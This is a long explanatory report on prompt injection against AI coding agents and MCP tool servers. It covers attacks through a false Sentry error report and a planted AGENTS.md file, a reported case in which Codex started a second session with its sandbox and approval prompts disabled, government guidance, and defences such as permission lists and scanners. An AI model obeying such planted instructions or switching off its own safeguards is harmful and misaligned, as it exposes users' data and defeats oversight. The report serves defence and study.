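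Markovic and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) gives the rate of about half for that change in settings. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives the same rate for running code. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because once Claude Code's requests go to an attacker's server, that server can send back commands in the next session. Only the lower rate, about a fifth, covers code that ran immediately.

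The results also don't show that Claude Code is safer than Codex by a particular margin, since the files and goals differed, though Markovic reports that the researchers found Claude much harder to fool. Neither KIberblick nor *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* gives the versions or models behind the rates. This omission matters because Shaikh and Montaruli found large differences between older and newer Claude models.

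Codex's sandbox first blocked the package by preventing network access. The agent then started a second Codex session with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. KIberblick, quoting Forever, says the model wrote the option that disabled them itself, while David says the file contained an instruction to use it.

#### Is there really nothing to fix?

npm has removed the malicious package, but there is no fix for the way agents read such files. Forever argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. As of 2 November, neither company had publicly responded to the research, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

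The design could change, although Forever is right that no single line of code is at fault. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex asks users to review certain automatic commands, called hooks, before they can run, but does not ask for a similar review of tool servers. Adding one would give users a chance to stop the attacker's server before it starts. OpenAI could also prevent a running agent from starting another session with fewer restrictions than its own.

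### The two attack paths compared

A Sentry error report reaches the model as a tool result, which the model should treat as data. The model is supposed to follow an AGENTS.md file, so in that case the mistake comes earlier, when the client assumes that the user or a colleague put the file in the folder.

| | False error report | Planted instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Where the outsider's text enters | Sentry's public channel for error reports | A folder on the user's computer |
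| How it reaches the model | An honest tool server returns it as a result | The agent loads it at the start of a session |
| What sets off the attack | A developer asks the agent to fix errors | A user starts the agent in that folder and gives it a task |
| Where the separation fails | Between text from strangers and Sentry's own guidance | Between files the user trusts and files from elsewhere |
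| What remains afterwards | The report in Sentry, and anything the code installed or stole | The changed settings, and anything the code installed or stole |

In Tenet's test, the planted text leaves the model's context when the session ends, but the report stays in Sentry, so another developer's agent may retrieve it the next day. Muncaster says that code run this way could give an attacker lasting access to the machine.

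With Codex, the agent itself makes the attack persistent. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's tool server starts in every later session, whichever folder the user works in. Deleting the instruction file doesn't remove the server. For Claude Code, the researchers' file changed only the settings of the folder it was in, so the redirection would affect later sessions there but not in other projects.

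A company investigating a false error report should find out which agents retrieved it and what they ran. If the attacker planted an instruction file, the company should also search every affected user's settings for tool servers and addresses that nobody recognises, and replace the agent's login tokens. Google Cloud points out that tools that look for malicious code don't detect harmful requests in everyday language, so ordinary scanners are unlikely to find either text beforehand.

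### Marking text by where it came from

One proposed defence is to mark outside text before it reaches the model, so that the model can distinguish it from real instructions. A common version, spotlighting, failed to prevent the attack in every configuration reported by *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a test of instructions planted in issues, the problem reports that people file on software projects. Earlier research had found that spotlighting makes models less likely to obey planted instructions but does not stop them completely. A model may recognise the mark and still follow the text.

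Tenet had a similar result. Agents ran its code even when they had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend blocking every action that isn't explicitly allowed instead of relying on such instructions.

A mark is more useful if software outside the model acts on it. For example, the client could record that a session has received text from strangers, and from then on refuse to install packages without a person's approval. This rule would hold even if the model believed the false report. The rule depends on accurate marks from the tool server, so Sentry's server would have to separate what outsiders submitted from what Sentry wrote. In Tenet's test, the two looked the same to the agent.

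The client would have to check an instruction file's origin before loading it. Windows and macOS can record that a file came from the internet, and they use this record to warn people before a downloaded program runs. The client could use the same record to ask the user before following a downloaded instruction file. The check would miss files that arrive without such a record, and nobody knows whether the file on the customer's computer had one.

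Even an instruction file written by a colleague may become unsafe if an attacker gets the agent to change it. One category of attack in *IssueTrojanBench* used planted text to try to make the agent loosen the rules in a project's AGENTS.md, and 84.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded. Companies should therefore review changes to instruction files the same way they review changes to code, and prevent agents from changing these files unsupervised.

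### Keeping agents that read outside text away from powerful tools

The attack on Sentry's users worked because the same agent could both read strangers' text and run programs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a shop's checkout page keeps failing. If the agent can only read the error reports and the shop's code and propose a change for the developer to review, a false report can still lead to a bad proposal, but it can't make the agent run anything.

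Many developers want the agent to test its own fix, which means running code. They could let it do so in a sandbox without real credentials or internet access. The attacker's code might still run there, but it would have little to steal and no direct way to send data out. The agent would still read outside text, but it would no longer meet the other two of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

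A company can also split the work between two agents. One reads the error reports and passes on only the name of the file that failed, the line number and the type of error. The other edits the code and never sees the reports. An ordinary program between them should check that the named file exists in the project and that the other values have the expected form. Without this check, a planted instruction could reach the second agent in a free-text summary. But the second agent loses the original error message, which is often the best clue, so the developer may have to read it and explain the problem in their own words.

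VPN Central recommends that agents not run commands automatically after reading logs and error reports. This is simpler than running two agents, but it relies on the developer to recognise a bad command. A request to install an unfamiliar package may look normal during a repair.

For instruction files, the corresponding measure is to start agents only in the folder of a known project. According to KIberblick, Claude Code looks for instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts, and since September it has also read an AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. A subfolder of Downloads is therefore not a safe place to start Claude Code. For a quick task on a downloaded file, KIberblick suggests creating an empty folder, which should also be outside Downloads.

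### Requiring approval for a new tool server

Requiring a person to approve every new tool server would have no effect on the Sentry attack, because the company had already approved Sentry's server and the attacker didn't add another. The rule would apply to the planted-file attack, which persists by adding a new tool server.

The client should enforce this approval just before starting the server. If the only check comes when the agent edits the settings file, an agent that has switched off its own prompts can avoid it. The user should see the command that will run as well as the server's name, since the attacker chooses the name and can make it sound harmless. In a company, an administrator could keep the list of permitted servers where neither the agent nor the employee can change it.

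This approval is less likely to cause fatigue than approving individual tool calls, because most users rarely add a tool server. The prompt should also look out of place if the user has only asked the agent to sort downloaded files.

The rule also needs to cover other settings that give an outsider control of the agent. The researchers' attack on Claude Code registered no tool server, so a check limited to tool servers would have missed it. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change in settings and often refuses suspicious ones. According to KIberblick, the approval prompt stopped the attack in half of the tests, but the reported rate doesn't separate attacks stopped by the prompt from those the model refused. A company can avoid depending on either by locking the model provider's address centrally, so that no instruction file or project setting can change it.

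## What government guidance and the MCP specification require

Security companies and researchers proposed most of the controls described so far, and in May 2026 governments published their own advice. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) released joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the six, also wrote a sheet on MCP alone, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The MCP specification has its own security rules, which its maintainers revised on 28 July 2026.

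### Five groups of risk

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, sorts agent risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Poor settings or weak separation let an attacker get further | A support agent keeps relying on old permission decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
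| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody intended, or carries out a harmful request | A malicious insider gets a software-update agent to delete the firewall logs |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | An overloaded group of agents selects a malicious tool, whose instructions spread from one agent to another |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents produce a wrong payment together, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

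In the procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to treat its output as trusted. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because they record every action under the agent's identity.

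The agencies call this a confused deputy, but they don't explain how a compromised tool gives the attacker the agent's access. A tool on the same machine might be able to read the agent's credentials. A remote tool server usually has only its own credentials, so the attacker would have to send the agent text that leads it to act. An approval prompt in the client could stop the agent from acting on that text, but it couldn't stop an attacker who has the agent's credentials, because that attacker doesn't need the client. If the payment system itself requires a person's approval, the attacker needs that approval in both cases.

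Unlike most published threat models, the firewall log scenario includes a dishonest employee. The employee, who is outside the privileged IT group, asks the agent to install a security patch and clear the logs. The agent does both because the organisation has given it write access across the file system. The agencies recommend checking which group the caller belongs to, denying agents write access to logs, and holding every request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it.

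This insider uses access that the agent has but they do not. None of the five scenarios involves an employee who, as in DTEX's tests, uses the agent to collect records they are already allowed to read. The agencies' advice on data loss prevention and detecting unusual behaviour would apply to that employee, but it is much less specific.

### Low-risk tasks first, or low-risk tasks only?

The joint guidance says in its introduction that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Its conclusion advises them to begin with such tasks, and its deployment chapter describes giving agents more access and independence in stages.

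Under the stricter of these two standards, the support agent from the earlier examples should not read customer records at all. The other would allow a company to start the agent on public help pages, then let it look up order statuses, and add customer records only if it had performed well. The stricter standard is far from current practice, since the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

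The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether a task needs an agent. Dropping a low-value process may be less risky than automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

### Which of the agencies' recommendations help against whom

The guidance recommends more than 100 practices and does not rank them. The ones below are most relevant to insider misuse and hijacked tool servers.

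| Recommendation | Against an insider | Against a hijacked tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Check the caller's identity and group | Stops requests beyond that person's rights | Little help, because the caller is genuine |
| Check authorisation at every request, through a central service | Stops requests beyond that person's rights | Limits what the server can make the agent do elsewhere |
| Allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly | Stops an employee from adding an unapproved tool | Keeps out many malicious servers and updates |
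| Write tool descriptions in a standard form without persuasive language | No help | Makes it harder to steer the model's choice of tool |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Helps only if someone else approves | Helps if the harm is visible in the call |
| Keep agents from writing to logs | Preserves the evidence | Preserves the evidence |
| Watch for behaviour that differs from the agent's normal pattern | May reveal a bulk search | May reveal calls that don't fit the task |

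Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. If software outside the model enforced this rule, it would cover the Codex session that started a second session with its sandbox and prompts switched off.

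The agencies want logs to record user prompts, tool calls, what the agent stores in memory, and its reasoning, decisions and actions. They concede that these logs are very large and repetitive, and that useful signs are hard to find in them. They recommend storage-efficient methods but don't say which entries a company could safely drop. A company should drop the prompts and tool results last, because they show where an instruction came from.

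### The NSA's eight weaknesses

The NSA names eight weaknesses in the design and use of MCP:

- **Access control:** many implementations have no sign-in, and those that do often fail to distinguish reading from changing or deleting.
- **Structured data:** programs may accept complex messages without checking them strictly, which can let an attacker's code or instructions through.
- **Approval:** a trusted server can often gain new abilities without a new approval.
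- **Tokens and sessions:** a thief may be able to reuse them and pose as a legitimate client.
- **Careless set-up:** a company might build an unprotected server for weather reports and later connect it to sensitive data.
- **Inconsistent behaviour:** two agents may interpret the same request differently because of earlier text in their contexts, and an attacker can exploit this.
- **Audit logs:** many implementations record little or nothing.
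- **Overload:** an attacker can exhaust a server with complex or repeated tasks.

Three months later, Deadbugz did what the point about approval describes when it changed its tool descriptions after clients had begun using it. But none of the sheet's nine recommendations deals with approval, so a company that needs advice on it has to use the joint guidance.

The NSA overstates its point when it says that the core specification sets no mandatory requirements for managing a token over its lifetime. The November 2025 authorisation rules that the sheet cites, from the Model Context Protocol (2025), contain one. The service that issues tokens must replace the refresh token regularly if the client is a program that cannot keep a secret, such as an application on a user's computer. The NSA is right that short-lived access tokens are only a recommendation, and that an implementer can leave out authorisation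 altogether.

### How the NSA's recommendations work

| Recommendation | Who it helps against | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose maintained MCP projects and audit their code | Hijacked server | Abandoned servers don't receive security fixes |
| Separate tools and data by sensitivity | Both | Neither attacker can use a public-data tool to reach private records |
| Validate every input | Both, in part | It stops malformed requests but not well-formed requests for too much |
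| Restrict what each tool can do | Both | A restricted tool has less to offer either attacker |
| Sign messages | Neither directly | Both attackers can produce validly signed messages |
| Filter tool outputs | Hijacked server | A filter may catch instructions in a result |
| Log every call | Both | Investigators can reconstruct what happened |
| Track and fix known flaws | Mostly hijacked server | Outsiders can exploit published flaws |
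| Scan the network for MCP servers | Both | It finds servers that staff set up without approval or left open |

#### Message integrity

MCP relies on the encrypted connection to protect messages and doesn't itself check whether they were altered on the way. The NSA suggests adding a digital signature to sensitive messages. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that it matches the message. If someone changes a refund from $50 to $5,000 on the way, the check fails. The signed message should also include an expiry time and something that identifies repeats. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine refund request and send it again the next day.

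A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show that the sender is honest. In the postmark-mcp case, the server would have received a correctly signed call and still added its hidden recipient. Signing mainly protects against someone who can interfere with traffic between the client and the server, and none of the cases described so far depended on such interference.

#### Least privilege at each tool call

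The NSA advises companies to treat every tool call as potentially high-risk. Each tool should have access only to the files, networks and other resources it needs, and the operating system should block everything else. A tool that looks up refunds could then reach the refund database but not the payroll files on the same machine. This limit applies regardless of the model's output, but it does not stop an employee from requesting every refund in the database, because the tool needs access to those records to work.

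The joint guidance adds a check of the request itself, in which a central service decides before each action whether the agent may perform it. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, the agent checked its permissions only at start-up and kept relying on the result, so the attacker could use account functions that should have required a new check each time.

For private data, the NSA prefers a tool server that the company runs locally. It also recommends filtering outgoing connections to allow only particular addresses and kinds of request.

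#### Outputs and audit records

The NSA wants companies to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review. Software between the tool and the next step should check the output's length, look for forbidden terms and try to detect planted instructions. The NSA also warns that security products able to inspect MCP traffic are still immature.

The log of each call should contain the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. An investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that a saved copy of the result is genuine, but cannot recover the text from it. If the company keeps no copy, nobody can check later whether the result contained a planted instruction, so the full result is worth keeping when a tool returns text written by outsiders.

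### Authorisation in the five MCP revisions

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, had no authorisation rules and left clients and servers to agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 revision added an authorisation framework based on OAuth, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The June 2025 revision aimed to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for other servers. It required clients to state which server they want a token for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The authorization server can then tie each token to that server, and every other server must reject it. For example, a hostile text-formatting server that receives a token from the support agent's client cannot use it at the ticket server. This protection depends on whether the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization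 Security Considerations*, 2026).

In November 2025, the MCP maintainers added a way for clients to ask for permissions in steps, one of the major changes in that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification is the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). One of its changes is meant to protect clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one of these servers might trick the client into sending it a sign-in code from an honest one. Under the new rules, an authorization server should include its identity in its reply, and the client must check that this matches the identity it expected before using the code. If the server doesn't advertise the feature and omits its identity, the client may still proceed. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says the maintainers expect to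 require the identity in a future revision.

A client must also keep credentials from one authorization server separate from those of any other. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the maintainers are phasing out the older method by which clients register themselves automatically.

The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, and with them the session identifiers that worried the NSA. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list, servers that need to remember something between calls should issue a "handle", a short reference that the model passes back later. For servers with a sign-in, the Model Context Protocol guidance on tools advises checking the caller's rights on every call, because the handle is only a name. This is close to Hardy's distinction between naming a file and having the right to open it. On a server without a sign-in, anyone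 who has the handle can use it.

### A token that can only read tickets

In OAuth, a scope is a permission in a token. Suppose an employee asks the support agent why a refund is late, and the company's ticket server follows the July 2026 rules.

1. The client calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses and replies that the caller needs permission to read tickets.
2. The client opens a sign-in page in the employee's browser. The employee signs in and agrees to let the agent read tickets.
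3. The authorization server issues a token that works only at the ticket server, only for reading and, in this example, only for an hour.
4. The agent reads the ticket and then tries to close it. The server refuses, because closing a ticket needs permission to write.
5. The client can ask the employee for that permission, and the employee can decline.

If a customer had planted an instruction to change the ticket, the server would have refused that too. The server may also list only the tools that a token permits, in which case the model would not be given the tool for closing tickets.

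The token's scope restricts the agent, the employee using it and anyone who steals the token. It does not restrict a hijacked ticket server, because that server checks the scope. The server's own credential for the ticketing system limits what a hijacked server can do, and the MCP rules leave others to set that credential's scope. A company worried about hijacked servers should therefore examine that credential first.

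Permissions can also build up. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a client that needs an additional scope requests it along with the earlier ones, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. After the employee lets the agent close one ticket, later tokens may also carry write permission. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance instead recommends that organisations withdraw extra rights as soon as the sub-task is finished. A company can reconcile the two by having its authorization server issue write permission for only a few minutes.

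### What the protocol leaves to implementers

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification sets out principles for user consent, data privacy and safe tool use, but states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Developers of clients and servers have to build the consent screens and access controls themselves and document the risks.

A protocol governs the messages between two programs. A valid tool call looks the same whether a person read and approved it, approved it without reading it, or never saw it.

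A client can also conform to the specification while running every tool without asking the user. In the specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation, but only when they are in capitals. The overview says in lower case that applications must obtain the user's explicit consent before using any tool, and the detailed rules on tools say only that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse.

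Servers have firmer duties and MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. These rules help against an insider, since a server that follows them will refuse requests that exceed the employee's rights, but the operator of a hijacked server can ignore them. Under the July revision, a server's list of tools also must not change as a side effect of other requests. Deadbugz appears to have broken this rule two weeks later by changing its tool descriptions after three calls, and the protocol could not have prevented it.

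Protection against a hijacked server has to come from the client and the services behind the tools. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's labels for its own tools unless they trust the server, but it only recommends most other client-side safeguards.

The authorisation rules are also optional and cover only servers that a client reaches over the web. A local server started by the client should take its credentials from its local environment, such as stored settings. People who ran postmark-mcp on their own machines would therefore have gained little from the OAuth revisions.

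The NSA notes that the specification contains only basic guidance on logging and leaves audit requirements to implementers. The July revision phases out MCP's own logging feature in favour of general tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It also describes how to pass a tracking identifier from one call to the next, which could help an investigator follow a request through several servers. Neither change requires anyone to keep an audit log.

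### A design flaw or intended behaviour?

In April 2026 OX Security, which later studied publicly listed MCP servers, said that one of the ways MCP starts local servers is a design flaw. Anthropic, which created MCP, said the behaviour was intended. To use a local server, the client starts a program on the user's computer, and the client's settings determine which program. Anyone who can influence those settings may be able to choose what the computer runs.

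Anthropic has a good case for its position. The feature is meant to start programs, and the protocol cannot distinguish a program the user wants from one an attacker chose. If an application lets strangers influence its settings, that is a separate mistake by its developers, who know best who should be allowed to change those settings.

The case for calling it a flaw is that many developers build on the same protocol and software kits, so a risky default spreads to all their products. Each developer must notice the danger and guard against it separately, and some will fail. A safer default, such as refusing to start an unfamiliar program until the user agrees, would protect users of all those products.

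The NSA's sheet supports both sides. It says that safe defaults depend on careful implementation and good coding, but also on clearer protocol specifications. It concludes that MCP's security currently relies more on implementers' discipline than on guarantees in the protocol. Anthropic's answer explains why the feature exists, but it doesn't show that the default has to be so permissive. The planted instruction file aimed at Codex, which registered an attacker's tool server, is a later example of why the default matters. The July 2026 list of changes to MCP includes none to how clients start local servers.

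The July revision led to a similar argument about responsibility. Akamai's researchers found that it removes several long-standing risks from the protocol but gives developers new weak points to defend, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* likewise describes a shift of critical duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, the protocol no longer tracks sessions, so each server's developer has to make sure that one user cannot use a handle to continue another user's work. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that an MCP deployment may involve several systems and organisations, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a given check.

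### Who has to follow these rules

Neither government document creates a legal duty. The agencies that issued the joint guidance describe it as general material, not to be treated as legal advice, and accept no liability for its use. The NSA published its sheet as part of its work for national security systems, the US military and defence contractors, but presents the measures as recommendations even for them.

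The MCP specification is a voluntary standard, so a "MUST" binds developers only if they want their software to conform. Older software will also remain in use for some time, because the maintainers keep phased-out features for at least twelve months.

A company can make any of these rules binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. The contract should require the tool server to use MCP's optional authorisation rules, because a clause requiring only conformance to MCP would allow a server with no sign-in. It should also specify which scopes the server may request for the services behind it, what the server's operator must log, and how long the operator must keep the logs.

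## Restricting and scanning tool servers

A contract gives a company someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't stop a hostile tool server from violating the terms. Some controls work regardless of what the server's publisher intends or what the model decides. A company can restrict a server to a short list of permissions, check its tools and calls against written rules, or scan it before installation. Scanning has so far proved the least reliable of these measures.

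### A permission list for each server

Local tool servers normally run with broad privileges. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that limits them to the privileges on a declared list. The idea comes from Android, where an app must declare that it uses the camera or the internet.

The list draws on a fixed set of permissions, such as reading files, running programs and connecting to the network. Ideally the server's developer would write the list and ship it with the server. Since developers don't yet do this, the researchers had one language model draft a list five times from the server's code and documentation, and a second model merge the drafts. This produced lists for 296 of the most popular MCP servers.

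They then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results. The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is based on only 21 verdicts, of which 17 were favourable. Four more developers were still discussing their lists, and 71 never replied. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and the generated lists matched exactly in 28 cases. Most of the others differed by a single permission. Usually the model had left out a permission, which would break a function but not expose any data.

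According to the generated lists, 83 per cent of the servers need to connect to the network and 74 per cent need to read files. Permissions this broad would still allow most thefts, so AgentBound prompts the user, when the server starts, to choose which folders the server may open and which addresses it may contact. AgentBound then runs the server in a sandboxed container that holds only the chosen folders and settings, and a firewall blocks all addresses the user did not choose.

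AgentBound requires the user to approve a folder again each time it changes, which risks approval fatigue. It also installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so code that runs during installation, like that in the imitation Postgres package, might still send a message out, although only from inside the container.

### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server designed to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it couldn't read the key.

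AgentBound was then tested on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight, missed five, and stopped only some of the attacks combined in the remaining server. One of the eight offered map searches but switched to an attacker's address while running, and the firewall blocked the connection. AgentBound also stopped poisoned tool descriptions when the planted instructions depended on files or other resources outside the list of permitted resources.

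Most of the missed attacks stayed within the servers' permissions. One server had a flaw that let an attacker insert database commands, but it needed database access for its normal work. Another server provided the time, but its description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. That server was allowed to make payments, so redirecting them did not violate its permissions.

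The researchers wrote or checked the lists for these tests, and one of them played the user who granted the permissions. A user who grants access to an entire home folder would get much less protection. AgentBound confines only MCP servers, so if the client has its own tool for reading files, a planted instruction can make the agent use that tool outside the container.

The slowdown is small. Servers took between about 90 and 430 milliseconds longer to start, not counting the time to download and install them. Once a server was running, each operation took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 milliseconds longer on Linux. A model takes far longer than that to answer, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

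*MAP* (2026) describes a narrower limit for database servers. A check compares the kind of operation in each query with a ceiling set for that server, so a server meant only for reading could not delete records even if its credentials allowed it. In controlled tests, no forbidden operation reached the database. This check would not stop a permitted query from returning far too many records.

### A formatting tool next to an email tool

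Suppose the support agent from the earlier examples uses two local tool servers, one that formats text and one that sends email. The formatting server receives text from the client and returns it formatted. It doesn't need access to files or the network, so the company can block both.

Now suppose the publisher of the formatting server adds code that copies every text it receives. The code can still read a customer's order history when the agent passes it in for formatting, but it has no connection to send the copy through. It also can't search the computer for more data.

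The same restriction would make the email server useless, because it has to contact the email service and needs an access token to do so. The company can still block its access to all other files and network addresses. A hostile version of the server then can't search the computer or contact its publisher directly, but it can still add a hidden recipient to emails, as postmark-mcp did.

| What a hostile server tries | Formatting server with no files or network | Email server limited to the email service |
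|---|---|---|
| Read other files on the computer | Blocked | Blocked |
| Connect to the publisher's computer | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email data to the publisher itself | Blocked | Possible |
| Return text that steers the model | Possible | Possible |

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found the same gap in experiments with real MCP servers. Checking that a call is permitted doesn't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary input to an authorised destination. The company therefore still needs to limit recipients, as in the postmark-mcp case.

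That limit also helps with the last row of the table. The container restricts the formatting server's code, but the server's text could still lead the model to email a stranger. The time server that AgentBound missed worked in much the same way.

All of this applies only to servers that the company runs. Deadbugz also offered a formatting tool, but its server ran on a remote machine, so a container on the user's computer would have no effect on the server's code.

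### Checking tools and calls against written rules

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) decides whether to admit a tool and later whether to allow each call. It first collects evidence from the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in a trial run with imitation services, and its source code. It turns the evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool connects to the network", and a logic program applies the company's rules to them. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule produced it.

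Of the 16 tools in the test set, eight were harmless and eight were malicious versions of real open-source tools with unchanged descriptions. One of the malicious tools was a document converter that sent the text it converted to an outside address. The results show that a tool's description reveals little about whether the tool is malicious.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools wrongly rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools admitted with restrictions, of 8 |
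|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus operating-system requests | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus effects in a trial run | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

ToolGuardian did no better than a coin toss when it used only the tools' descriptions. Ravindran and Deochake report that its overall accuracy was highest, at 88 per cent, when it also used the trial run. At that stage it gave the verdict "admit with restrictions" to the two malicious tools it had missed and to all eight harmless tools, so a company would have depended on the restrictions to contain the malicious ones. When ToolGuardian read the source code, it caught one more malicious tool, but it also rejected harmless ones with powerful functions, including a program for controlling the computer's terminal.

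To test how ToolGuardian handles calls, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. It handled all 20 correctly. In one example, it allowed an agent to read a database and to update a GitHub project, but not to update the project after reading the database, because the records could leave the company that way. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls from a simpler version of the program, that version wrongly allowed four of the multi-step scenarios.

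The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score means less than it seems to. A real support agent would be harder to restrict, because it reads customer records and sends email all day and a ban on that combination would stop its work. The rule would have to let the agent email customers their own order history but not someone else's.

Ravindran and Deochake assume that the enforcement program runs correctly and that no tool can tamper with it. They did not test a tool that attacks ToolGuardian itself. AgentBound makes a similar assumption about Docker, which provides its containers, and the Linux kernel. Companies already trust such software for other purposes, but a flaw in it could remove every restriction. The enforcement program should therefore run where neither the agent nor any tool server can change it.

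### How much do scanners find?

Companies would have less need to confine tool servers if scanners could reliably detect the dangerous ones. To test whether scanners can do this, Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack, and scanned them with two free tools, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

The first scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly checks descriptions and how data flows between tools. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code and settings, detected more than half. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with malicious tool results.

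The researchers assembled the servers from a small set of components, including only ten malicious tools, so the ten servers in a group were often very similar. They included no harmless servers, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate. The test also showed that mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes another scanner that runs the tools it inspects, and recommends an additional sandbox for untrusted servers that the scanner has to run in their original form. Scans with AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost roughly $0.50 each, and the results varied between runs.

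In their large-scale study, Zha and colleagues looked for mistakes by honest developers. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, examined 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers checked only the reports from their sample of 100 servers, so the total number of real flaws is unknown. They also ran four other methods on that sample and counted a report as confirmed if they could reproduce the effect on an isolated machine.

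| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model reading the code unaided | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner, from Cisco | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP's advantage was largest for flaws that arise when an attacker uses several tools in turn. It confirmed 19 of these, and the unaided model found six. One such flaw was in a server for controlling a web browser. Opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file are ordinary actions, but together they could send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The vendor first called the report out of scope, then fixed the problem about two weeks later.

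SCAN-MCP also missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found and 44 that the unaided model found. Its filters probably removed some of these. Without the filters, it confirmed 168 flaws instead of 124, but the number of reports to check rose from 150 to 519. SCAN-MCP also skipped about a tenth of the tools because it couldn't locate their code, and it did not look for dangerous combinations across servers, such as a warehouse server and an email server.

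Other scanners also raise false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that an earlier scanner often flagged ordinary access to files or programs as evidence of a compromise. A company that receives many such warnings will probably start to ignore them. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, so scans are better for rejecting obviously bad servers than for deciding which ones can run unconfined.

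### Why these tests say little about insiders

In the AgentBound and ToolGuardian studies, the attacker controls a tool, and in Zhao and colleagues' scanner test the users act in good faith. An insider can misuse the agent without changing a tool. With AgentBound, the insider might even be the person who chooses which folders and addresses a server may use.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes another program for checking agents' actions, states the underlying assumption that the policy represents the user's intended behaviour. The guarantee does not cover harm that the policy permits, so a policy that follows the user's intentions offers no protection when the user intends to steal.

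In a test of *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The check allowed the email because the policy didn't forbid it.

Companies can write stricter policies. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Separating the two permissions would restrict insiders as well as hostile tools, but many employees have good reasons to read documents and send them.

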